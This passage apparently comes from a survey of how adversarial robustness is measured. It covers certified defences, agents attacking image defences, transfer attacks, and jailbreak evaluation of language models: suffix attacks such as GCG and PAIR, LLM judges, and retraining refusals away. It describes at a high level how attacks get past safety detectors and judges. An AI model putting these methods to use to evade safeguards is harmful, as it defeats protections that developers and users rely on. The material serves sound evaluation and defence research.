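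Masking cannot inflate a certificate, because a certificate covers even the changes that no attack would find. For the toy classifier with rounding, a change of less than 0.15 moves each rounded number by at most 0.1, so the score stays at 0.5 or above. This proof gives the correct distance, while the gradient attack and CLEVER both fail to. The integer-programming solver for decision trees also gives the correct distance when it finishes its search, because it uses the trees' actual thresholds rather than slopes.

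Certificates for random defences depend on what the attacker knows about the random draws. The proof for Levine and Feizi's random-masking classifier assumes that the attacker alters the image before the system draws the masks. An attacker who knew the masks in advance could alter pixels that are visible in more of the masked images than average, and might flip a close vote despite the certificate.

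### Can software do the attacking?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. Agents, which are language models that write and run their own code, now offer a way to test that conclusion. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the description and code of a defence and asked for images that defeat it. The score depends only on how many of the images the defence gets wrong.

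The benchmark has 75 defences. The code for 51 of them came from public research projects. Carlini and colleagues found these by narrowing more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable ones, of which they could get only 46 to run. The other 24 come from a self-study course and are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

An agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences defeated 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Giving an agent the published paper that explained how to break a defence didn't improve the results much. Carlini and colleagues caution that defeating a defence in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original is broken, because some of the implementations may be simplified or badly tuned.

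These results are from early 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since, so current agents would probably defeat more defences. A capable agent would be useful for comparing defences because it could put the same effort into attacking each one, whereas human experts choose which defences are worth their time. But at the success rates of 2025, a failed attempt is very weak evidence that a defence is strong. The gap between the exercises and the real projects also suggests a new source of error, since a defence with badly organised code could score higher than an equally weak one with clean code.

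## Does a ranking against a fully informed attacker hold for other attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues point out that a more powerful attacker can always mimic a weaker one. A defence's true worst-case performance is therefore a lower limit on its performance against any weaker attacker allowed to make the same changes. A developer who can't predict who will attack can at least rely on this limit.

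Published white-box figures don't always hold for other attackers, because gradient masking can make them too high. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) warns that a defence that masks gradients may still fail against an attacker without the weights.

The limit matters because attackers can come near it. Designs leak, and an attacker may not need a leak if attacks transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one model also fools another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on purifiers, which clean up an image before a classifier receives it. A company may keep its purifier private, but researchers have often published similar ones. The attacker knew the classifier but couldn't send images to the purifier under test. Wang and colleagues developed each altered image on a public purifier called DDIM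 and then tried it on eight others. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded on 58% to 96% of images, depending on the purifier.

How well an attack transfers depends heavily on which stand-in defence the attacker develops it on. Wang and colleagues' attack on a purifier called DiffPure succeeded on 63.6% of images when they developed it on DDIM, but on only 7.4% when they used a simple blurring filter. Secrecy protects a defence from an attacker who picks a poor stand-in, but the defender can't control which stand-in the attacker picks.

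A white-box score for one model also doesn't show how many other systems the same attack would defeat. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count the fewest distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models. For a group of eight language models, their search needed 5.4 attacks on average to get a harmful answer from all eight. After they trained the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, it needed 4.1. In a group of ten smaller models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. These counts are upper bounds, but a defence that resembles everyone else's may be easier to defeat in practice than its score suggests.

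### How the order can reverse

The lower limit applies to each defence separately, so it doesn't determine how defences rank against weaker attackers. Suppose a spam email has 100 words and the spammer may only remove words. Filter A gives every word the same weight and lets the email through once any three are gone. Filter B blocks the email if it contains either of two particular words, and ignores the other 98. A white-box attacker needs three removals to get past A and two to get past B, so A is stronger against that attacker.

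Suppose instead that the spammer doesn't know how either filter works, and can only send emails and see which arrive. The spammer can remove at most three words from each email. The first attempt gets past filter A, because the even weights that help A against an informed attacker also mean that removing any three words is enough. Against filter B, three random words include the right two about once in 1,650 attempts. A blocked email doesn't show whether one of the right words was removed, because removing one has the same result as removing neither. A hundred emails can test at most 300 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so the spammer has at most a 6% chance of success. B is therefore much stronger than A against this spammer.

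The order changes again if the spammer's test emails may have any number of words missing. The spammer removes the first 50 words, then more or fewer, halving the range each time, to find the fewest opening words whose removal lets the email through. The last of these is the later of the two words the spammer needs to remove. Repeating the search with that word already removed finds the other one. The two searches take at most 14 emails in total, after which the spammer can evade B with two removals. An evaluator who ranks defences against query-only attackers therefore has to state how many queries the attacker gets and whether the queries must also stay within the budget.

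### What attackers seem to do

Some researchers think that white-box tests concentrate on the wrong attacker. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined pages from a security company's working phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been around for decades.

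They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Even a few hundred queries may be hard to get in practice. The first layers of Facebook's spam system, for example, are meant to block attacks at scale, such as those that send many queries, and the system doesn't return its result immediately. A spammer would struggle to run the 14-email search on a system like that.

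This evidence shows that simple attacks are common, but it is weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A competent white-box attacker would try to make the detector confidently wrong, and those pages wouldn't be in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't query, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for what attackers do and adds no incidents.

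An attacker without gradients may also run much the same search as a white-box attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker as trying random changes and keeping the best, whereas a white-box attacker would use the gradient to choose which changes to try. If this model is realistic, both attackers are looking for the same weak points, but the one without gradients takes longer to find them.

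Gilmer and colleagues object more fundamentally that many attackers don't start from an existing input and change it slightly. Spammers create image spam from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors, who write programs that encrypt their harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it, would limit themselves to altering a few features of a randomly chosen malicious program. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. In 2018 the researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. Against attackers like these, a ranking by smallest change may be irrelevant whether the test is white-box or black-box.

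White-box tests also assume that the attacker moves last. If attackers settle on a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. A detector that does badly in a white-box test can then do well against attackers who keep using that method, if its developer keeps retraining it.

### Comparisons that tested more than one kind of attacker

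Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested white-box and black-box attackers against AdvDA, a detector that converts each Windows program into an image and was designed for regular retraining on new malware. The white-box attacker could change every pixel of the image by up to 8/255. The black-box attacker saw only the detector's score and edited the program itself, routing some of its function calls through added instructions that do nothing. Li and colleagues produced defended versions of the detector by including one attack or the other in training. For a fair comparison, they attacked only malware that every version detected beforehand.

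| Detector | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success | Malware detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained on white-box attacks | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Trained on black-box attacks | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

The second detector is by far the strongest in the white-box test, where the third is no better than having no defence, but the third is the best of the three in the black-box test. A developer who relied on the white-box results would choose the second detector, against which black-box attacks succeed about twice as often as against the third. It also misses more ordinary malware. The size of the black-box gap is uncertain because the attack success rates varied a lot from month to month.

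The two attackers differed in the changes they could make as well as in what they knew, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the reversal. The white-box attacker could alter the image without keeping the program working, but the black-box attacker had to keep it working. For the same reason, white-box losses aren't an upper bound on black-box losses. Another version, trained on pixel changes of up to 2/255, lost 3.2% of malware to white-box attacks of that size but 13.8% to the black-box attack. To separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of the allowed changes, someone would have to test a white-box attacker that makes the same kinds of program edits as the black-box one.

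Wang and colleagues' tests of purifiers come closer, since the images, the classifier and the budget stayed the same. They compared an attack that ignored the purifier with the attack developed on DDIM. The first succeeded on 19.4% of images with JPEG compression and 6.2% with a purifier called SSNI. (Part of the 19.4% is probably due to the compression, since 10.6% of images were misclassified with no attack.) The DDIM attack reversed their order, succeeding on 82.2% with JPEG and 91.2% with SSNI. But only three of the 28 pairs among the eight purifiers changed order.

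Neither of those attackers had access to the purifier under test. Wang and colleagues did run a white-box attack on four networks with adversarial training, and they also tested each network on the images they had developed on the other three.

| Network | White-box attack success | Average success of attacks from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 7.1% |
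| Swin-B | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 9.8% |

Only ResNet-50 and Swin-B swap places, and their white-box results differ by one image in 500. The white-box ranking was a good guide here, although the attack took only ten steps and a stronger attack might change the first column. All four networks use the same kind of defence. Rankings probably carry over less well between defences that work in different ways, as with Li and colleagues' detectors.

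A defence that fails a white-box test might still be worth having if the developer can keep it secret. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on nine defences, including four that Tramèr and colleagues had defeated with white-box attacks. Their strongest attacker had the defence's training data and could query the defence, and used both to build a substitute to attack. Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%, so secrecy evidently didn't help most of them much.

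Apruzzese and colleagues nevertheless see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. That seems right for a defence that is cheap and easy to replace. But it is risky to choose a defence that must stay in place for years on this basis, because a single leak could give attackers full knowledge of the system, and the white-box ranking would then apply.

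### Knowing the weights and controlling them

Even a white-box attacker can usually affect the result only by changing the input, a restriction that Li and colleagues state explicitly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models has dropped this restriction. An attacker who has the weights may now fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) or prune it (delete parts of the network).

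Suppose a language model answers a forbidden request only if the user changes at least ten words of it. Someone who downloads the weights and trains the refusals away doesn't have to change any words. The original model's minimum is still ten, but it no longer measures how hard misuse is. That now depends on the training examples, computing and skill that the retraining takes. A certificate proved for the original weights doesn't cover the retrained ones.

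For image classifiers, Rando and colleagues note, letting the attacker modify the model would make the problem trivial, since the attacker could just retrain it to be inaccurate. Whether retraining helps a real attacker depends on whose copy has to give the wrong answer. A spammer who steals a mail provider's filter knows everything about it and can change the stolen copy, but the provider's own copy still decides which emails arrive. Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a language model only needs a private copy to produce them, and doesn't mind if retraining damages the model's other abilities.

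The assumption that an attacker knows the whole system but doesn't control it fits a service that runs a publicly available model on its own servers. It also fits a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition, who can buy the same phone and study its software but has to fool the stolen one. White-box measures, including the minimum change count, suit these cases as long as the attacker is limited to small changes. Attackers of a spam filter with a secret design know less at first, but the same assumption applies if the design leaks.

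Full control is the right assumption when people can run the model on their own computers, as with any language model whose weights are public. It also applies to a web filter on a home computer if the teenager it is meant to restrict has the administrator password. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers gives them some control over the model but very little knowledge of it, so the company has to test against harmful training examples as well as harmful inputs.

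The same weights can fall into both groups. If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a public language model, an outsider can only make it misbehave through the messages they send. The bank can reasonably choose between two such models by how many changes an attack needs. The publisher of the weights also has to consider people who will retrain them. For that purpose, the model that takes more changes to attack may be the worse choice if its refusals are easier to train away.

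## How are the measures applied to language models?

Attackers usually try to make a language model give an answer that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. Researchers call an input that does this a jailbreak. The model receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An attacker can replace a token but can't alter it slightly, so evaluators count the changes.

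Evaluators seldom limit what an attacker may write to a language model. Rando and colleagues trace this to the attacker's goal, which is to get a harmful answer. Such an answer is unacceptable whatever the user typed, so any text can count as an attack. Image researchers needed a limit because a large enough change to a picture also changes its correct label. Success is also harder to recognise than with a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong, because someone has to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful.

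### Counting tokens

For a request that the model refuses, the minimum change count is the smallest number of tokens an attacker must replace to get a forbidden answer. For a safety detector, a model that labels requests as harmful or harmless, it is the smallest number of replacements that gets a harmful request labelled "harmless".

Counting replacements doesn't account for added or removed text. "Delete the old files now" and "Please delete the old files" differ in all five word positions, although adding "please" and removing "now" turns the first into the second.

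Many attacks leave the request unchanged and add text after it, called a suffix. The count is then the smallest number of added tokens that gets a forbidden answer. Evaluators usually fix the length of the suffix and report the share of requests that the model still refuses, which corresponds to robust accuracy at one budget. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{94}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so a search can try only a tiny fraction and may miss one that works.

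### Input tokens per output token

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) was an early attempt to measure an attacker's control over a language model. Fort picked random tokens and searched for an input that would make the model output exactly those tokens. On Pythia-70M, a very small open model, the attacker had to choose about 8 input tokens for each output token. The search chose input tokens one at a time and never revised them, so a better search might need fewer than 8.

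Most of Fort's experiments gave the attacker more power by letting them directly change the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. An attacker could have this access in systems that insert images or retrieved documents as activations instead of text. Fort's attack multiplier, $\kappa$, is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate for each input token whose activations they control. It was 24 for Pythia-70M and over 100 for the two largest Pythia models in the experiments.

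Larger models have more activations per token, so Fort also compared the two sides in bits. If each token has $d$ activations of $p$ bits, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the attack resistance is

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}.$$

For Pythia-70M, the attacker controls 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits per token and dictates 24.2 output tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits. The resistance is therefore about 21.7 input bits per output bit. It was between 15 and 25 for all five Pythia models, with no steady trend as model size increased, and was 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1.

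Fort offered these results as support for a theory that adversarial examples arise when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. The results are less useful for comparing defences against jailbreaks. Someone who wants forbidden instructions will accept them in any wording, and getting them should take much less control than dictating every token. The bit counts are also uncertain because a model may not use all 16 bits of each activation, in which case the true resistance is lower.

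### Tests with an attacker who knows the defence

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues tested seven defences on the open models Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their attack added a 20-token suffix to each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. In the white-box version, they developed the suffix against the complete defended system. In the black-box version, they developed it on the undefended model and then tried it on the defended one.

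Four of the defences are deterministic. PPL filters out text that looks improbable, while ICD, Self-reminder and PAT add protective text to the request. The three randomised defences alter the request before it reaches the model. Uniform replaces random tokens, Absorb masks them, and SmoothLLM changes random characters. The table gives the lowest and highest share of requests refused across the three models.

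| Defence | Refused, black-box attack | Refused, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 70% to 100% | 0% |
| ICD | 94% to 100% | 0% |
| Self-reminder | 86% to 100% | 0% |
| PAT | 86% to 100% | 0% to 2% |
| Uniform | 92% to 100% | 82% to 86% |
| Absorb | 86% to 100% | 80% to 88% |
| SmoothLLM | not reported | 62% to 68% |

PAT and Absorb have the same range in the black-box test. In the white-box test, PAT's best result was one refusal out of 50.

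The low figures for the deterministic defences depended on attacking the whole system. Chen and colleagues checked this on Llama-3-8B with the PPL filter, using a shorter version of the attack. It succeeded on 88% of requests when it took the filter into account and on 8% when it didn't. An evaluator who ignored the filter would therefore have reported that PPL stopped 92% of attacks. The full-length attack, which took the filter into account, succeeded on 99.3% of requests.

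A less obvious mistake reduced the attack's success almost as much, to 9.3%. The search and the finished system split the same text into different tokens, which can happen if there is an extra space before the suffix, so the model no longer received the tokens that the search had chosen. Success also varied with the random seed. One weakened version of the attack succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of the same requests in three runs with different seeds.

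### Why the randomised figures are probably too high

Chen and colleagues consider the 62% to 88% robustness measured for the randomised defences to be loose upper bounds. They argue that 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. For example, a suffix could ask the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous, and a detector might then classify the whole message as harmless. They therefore expect the true robustness to be low. They conclude that the random changes disrupt the attack's search, as they did for some image defences, so the search misses suffixes that would work.

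The example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an attacker gains nothing by using a suffix to ask for a refusal. It shows that 20 tokens can change a detector's label, but not that they can get a forbidden answer out of the model.

The black-box results provide better evidence. Vicuna-7B with Absorb refused 86% of requests in both versions of the test, so knowing the defence gave the attack no advantage. Against ICA, an existing attack that adds much more than 20 tokens, Vicuna-7B refused 66% of requests with no defence but only 16% with Uniform. A white-box attacker could also use ICA, so Vicuna-7B's score of 82% with Uniform can't hold for an attacker who is free to write longer text.

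Some of the fall to 16% may be a scoring error. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. If the random changes turned a harmful request into a harmless one, the model might answer it, and the answer would count as a successful attack.

### Proven counts for safety detectors

Proving anything about free text is difficult, so Chen and colleagues computed certificates for safety detectors instead. Their system makes many noisy copies of a request by replacing or masking random tokens, and a language model labels each copy. The system flags the request if the share of copies labelled harmful reaches a threshold.

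When the noise had a 10% chance of replacing each token, a detector based on GPT-4o provably withstood an average of 2.02 token replacements by an attacker, and one based on Llama-3-8B withstood 1.54. For suffix attacks, Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens of the request unchanged, added padding at the end, and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. With a 25% chance of replacement by noise, the Llama-3-8B detector withstood an average of 6.41 replacements by an attacker in that region. The certificates don't cover added or removed tokens, so this result doesn't guarantee that the detector withstands every six-token suffix.

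The averages depend heavily on the threshold of 0.000046, which means the system flags a request if the detector labels as few as 46 in a million noisy copies harmful. As with masked images, the proof relies on copies that hide every altered token. If the system masks each token with a probability of 0.1, it hides four particular tokens in one copy in 10,000 and five in one copy in 100,000. The threshold lies between these two shares, so the certificate can't exceed four tokens even if the detector labels every copy of the original request harmful. With a masking probability of 0.25, the limit is seven tokens. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 in six of their setups, the average fell to zero.

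A threshold this low could cause many false alarms. Chen and colleagues set it by testing harmless prompts, but they caution that the test doesn't independently estimate how often the detector would flag harmless requests in general.

More noise can also raise the count without making the detector more useful. In the suffix test, the average rose from 6.41 to 11.47 tokens when the chance of replacement went from 25% to 50%. At 100%, the average became infinite because the detector received no information from the text after the tenth token, which also meant it couldn't detect when a suffix changed the meaning of a request.

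### How many tokens carry the meaning

A good detector should change its answer once a request is no longer harmful. Chen and colleagues read the 50 requests and estimated how many tokens someone would have to remove to make each one harmless. On average, a request stayed harmful after 2.12 replacements, whichever tokens were replaced, but one more could make it harmless. If those estimates are right, the GPT-4o detector's average of 2.02 is close to the most an accurate detector could achieve on these requests, even though two tokens sounds like little protection.

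The count also grows when a request is repeated. When Chen and colleagues wrote each request five times in a row, the average count for the Llama-3-8B detector rose from 1.06 to 6.62 tokens, with a 25% chance of replacement in both cases. The attacker had to disguise every copy, although the request's meaning and the detector were unchanged. Counts on short and long prompts therefore aren't comparable.

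These certificates can't be used as lower bounds on the refusal rates in the table, because they apply to a detector's labels after an attacker has replaced a few tokens, whereas the refusal rates are for a language model's answers after an attacker has added 20. For the randomised defences, the true refusal rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to the reported figure.

### How the judge changes the attack success rate

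Most tests of jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that get a harmful answer. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that this rate describes a specific combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, and that changing any of these changes what the rate measures. They tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models with 100 harmful requests, and had three automated judges label the same answers. One defence, RPO, lowered the success rate according to one judge and raised it according to another.

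The judge is often another language model. Rando and colleagues describe three ways in which it can distort a comparison:

- Many judges treat any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to the attacker.
- An attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that a successful attack looks like a failure.
- A defence may filter answers with a model similar to the judge. In the extreme case, it uses the judge itself and blocks everything the judge would call harmful, which guarantees a perfect score.

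Even a fairly accurate judge can hide the difference between two strong defences. Suppose the judge labels 80% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones as harmful. If attacks truly succeed 1% of the time against one defence and 5% of the time against the other, the measured rates are 10.7% and 13.5%. The second rate is really five times the first, but it measures only about a quarter higher, and most of the measured successes are the judge's mistakes. If one defence also produces more garbled answers that the judge mislabels, the measured rates could rank the two defences in the wrong order.

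A language model used as a judge may label the same answer differently each time if its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, is above zero. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the effect with four attacks and five models. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For an attack called PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the rate by 15 to 54 points, and the largest drop was from 86% to 32%. Some of these tests used only ten requests, so a single changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same when the number of required verdicts changed.

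Monteuuis and colleagues recommend requiring more than five harmful verdicts before counting an attack as successful. This removes lucky successes but also discards real ones. If a judge recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time, that answer has about a 60% chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row. Requiring a majority of ten verdicts would be fairer. Setting the temperature to zero makes the verdicts repeatable, but the judge can then make the same mistake every time.

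### How many attempts the attacker gets

A jailbreak that works one time in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try again. Suppose defence A always fails on 10% of requests and never on the others, while defence B has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request. With one attempt per request, attacks succeed on 10% of requests against A and 5% against B. With 20 attempts, the success rate is still 10% against A but rises to 64% against B. A success rate should therefore be reported with the number of attempts allowed, just as robust accuracy should be reported with the attacker's budget.

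*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measured the effect of giving the PAIR attack more rounds to revise its prompt. With one version of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the success rate rose from 24% after one round to 47% after two and 69% after three. Testing with only one round would have made the model look much safer than testing with three.

Most attacks also have settings that the evaluator must choose. Maple and colleagues ran two attacks with many combinations of settings on 100 requests. They recorded the best and average success rates, and the share of requests on which at least one combination succeeded, which they call union coverage.

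| Attack and model | Combinations | Best | Average | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

With the best single combination, bijection learning succeeds against Llama-3.1-8B on 17% of requests, but an attacker who tried all 36 combinations would succeed on 43%. A developer who looked only at the best combination would therefore overestimate the model's resistance.

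Union coverage is the better number for a worst-case comparison, and AutoAttack combines its attacks on images in the same way. But it rises with the number of attempts even when the settings make no difference. If every attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of success, at least one of 36 attempts would succeed on 99.8% of requests, which is about what bijection learning achieved on Mistral-7B. To find out whether the settings matter, an evaluator would have to compare them with 36 repeats of the best setting.

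Maple and colleagues also propose reporting how far the best rate exceeds the average, as a fraction of the best. This measure is 0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral-7B, but it depends on how many poor settings the evaluator includes. Six of the 36 combinations averaged 66%, and the other 30 averaged 6%. Leaving out those 30 would lower the measure to about 0.19 without changing the threat to the model.

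### When failure to understand looks like safety

A model may give no harmful answer because it didn't understand the attack. Many attacks disguise a request, which the model has to decipher before it can answer.

Hong and colleagues compared six hosted models, including GPT-5.2, with five open models, most of them small. The same attacks produced new harmful answers at nearly the same rate in both groups, 20.4% for the hosted models and 21.2% for the open ones. But the models sometimes answered a plain request harmfully and then failed to give a harmful answer to the disguised version. This happened on 20.3% of requests for the open models but only 4.2% for the hosted ones.

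Overall, the attacks raised the share of harmful answers by about 16 points for the hosted models and by about 1 point for the open ones. The increase for the open models was small because they had already answered many of the requests without any attack and because the disguise sometimes confused them, so it does not show that they were far more resistant.

A defence can also reduce attack success by garbling requests or making the model less capable, but ordinary users will then get worse answers too. In tests by Hong and colleagues, one filter greatly reduced attack success but seriously damaged the model's answers to ordinary open-ended questions. As with accuracy on unaltered images, an evaluator needs to report how well the defended model still does its normal work. Rando and colleagues point out, though, that no single test set covers everything people use a language model for.

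### Would smaller tasks make defences comparable?

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should break the problem into parts they can measure. They also argue for limits on the attacker, partly because an attacker with no limits can usually get past any defence, which makes it hard to tell which defence is better.

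They also want separate tests for separate harms. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Suppose 20 of 100 test requests ask for copyrighted text. Model A complies with all 20 and with 5 of the other 80, while model B refuses all 20 but complies with 20 of the other 80. The attack's overall success rate is 25% against A and 20% against B, so B looks safer, even though it fails four times as often on everything except copyright.

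Schwinn and colleagues also propose using open models and shared leaderboards. Companies can change hosted models without notice, so a later researcher may not be able to repeat a test on the same system. The researchers present smaller tasks as an addition to work on the wider problem, not a replacement for it.

Rando and colleagues make a similar argument. Withstanding small pixel changes was necessary for an image classifier to be secure, though not sufficient, and it let researchers compare methods with numbers. They see no equally natural limit for language models. They are also less hopeful about progress, since researchers still haven't solved even the "toy" problem of small pixel changes after a decade of work.

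A limit on the input can also exclude the attacks that matter most. Rando and colleagues noted in 2025 that people still found stronger jailbreaks by hand than automated searches did, often through role-play or long conversations. A test that allows only a 20-token suffix would miss these. Gilmer and colleagues made the same objection to tests that allow only small pixel changes.

Limiting an attack's budget does not make its search stronger. Chen and colleagues limited every white-box attack to 20 tokens, and their results were still too loose to rank the randomised defences. Schwinn and colleagues point out that giving the attack an unlimited budget, a standard check for faulty tests on images, does not work for language models. Automated attacks on these models often fail even without a limit, so a failure might mean only that the search is poor.

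Small tasks are most convincing when the system itself limits the attacker and anyone can check the result. Suppose a shop's chatbot reads customer reviews of at most 200 characters and must keep a discount code secret. An attacker who posts one review really is limited to 200 characters, and the evaluator can search the chatbot's answers for the code, including obvious disguises such as the code spelled backwards. The shop could reasonably choose between two defences by the share of attacks that reveal the code, or by the length of the shortest review that reveals it. Another developer could not use either number to judge which defence is better at preventing instructions for a weapon.

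## Can the attacker's computation serve as the measure?

Attackers who can type anything they like into a language model eventually get past most defences. Two defences that attackers break on every request both have an attack success rate of 100%, even if one takes a second to break and the other a week. Security engineers have long used the work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system, to separate such cases. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

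### Steps, operations and hours

The simplest unit of effort is the optimisation step, one round in which an attack alters the input and checks the result. Steps are easy to count, but a step of one attack may take far more computation than a step of another.

Counting floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs, puts different attacks on one scale. A model with $N$ weights needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens, and computing the gradient takes about $4NL$ more. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare an attack called JailBroken, which puts the request into one of eight ready-made disguises, with GCG, which uses gradients to improve a suffix and tests 128 candidate suffixes at each step. On a model with 7 billion weights and inputs of typical length, a GCG step takes about 187 trillion operations and a JailBroken step about 3.5 trillion, a 53-fold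 difference that is hidden if each step counts as one attempt.

The ratio depends on what the evaluator includes. Ehghaghi and colleagues also charge the attacker for the judge, a model with 8 billion weights that reads about 2,000 tokens per answer. This adds about 32 trillion operations to either kind of step and reduces the ratio from 53 to about 6. (Several of their published totals are smaller than the cost of one judging call, so the totals evidently don't follow this formula exactly and are best read as rough comparisons.)

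Neither unit includes the time people spend thinking of an attack. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured that time directly. It had trained a classifier to filter out stories that describe an injury, and it paid people to find injuries the classifier missed. With a software tool that suggested word replacements, finding one took 13 minutes before adversarial training and 26 minutes afterwards. This twofold gain was much smaller than the filter's 1,200-fold gain on randomly sampled stories, where it cut the share of failures from 2.4% to 0.002%. The team also guessed that the tool had made the attackers about ten times faster, which would more than cancel the gain from adversarial training.

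Hours of work are the natural unit for attacks that people write by hand, but the count is hard to reproduce. A second team may be more skilled, and any team gets faster as it learns the system.

### Reading a curve of success against computation

An evaluator can plot the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request. The result is an inverted robustness curve, with computation in place of distance. A defence is better if its curve rises later or levels off lower. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve by the computation at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests, and record that value as infinite if the attack never reaches half within the test.

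They compared Qwen3-4B, an open model, with SafeRL, a version that its developers had trained further to refuse harmful requests. The PAIR attack, described earlier, uses a second language model to revise the prompt.

| Attack | Trillions of operations to reach 50%: Qwen3-4B | Trillions of operations to reach 50%: SafeRL | Success after ten steps: Qwen3-4B | Success after ten steps: SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
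| GCG | not reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |

The safety training made the model harder to attack with PAIR and JailBroken but easier to attack with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used prompts in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings of odd tokens. PAIR succeeds less often against SafeRL than against the original model, except when it uses very little computation.

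An attacker who only wants to break half the requests would choose JailBroken against either model, because it takes the least computation. On that basis, SafeRL takes about 16% more computation to break, and its weakness to GCG hardly matters unless the developer blocks the eight disguises.

The absolute amounts of computation are small. A rented processor that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would perform 189 trillion in about two seconds, and a defence that required ten times as many would add about 17 seconds. Actual runs are less efficient, but Ehghaghi and colleagues needed only 3 to 10 processor hours for a full GCG test on 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request.

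### When some attacks never succeed

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, counted attack steps as the defender used more computation. In one test, a model that answers questions about images had to name the shape of a football, and a white-box attacker altered the pixels to make it answer "cube". They prompted the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the image, then repeated a sentence saying the ball was round. Each repetition gave the model more text to process.

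The table shows the average number of steps the attack took to succeed, over 12 combinations of image and question. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 64 out of 255.

| Model | No sentence | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 (no adversarial training) | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE (light adversarial training) | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 (extensive adversarial training) | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

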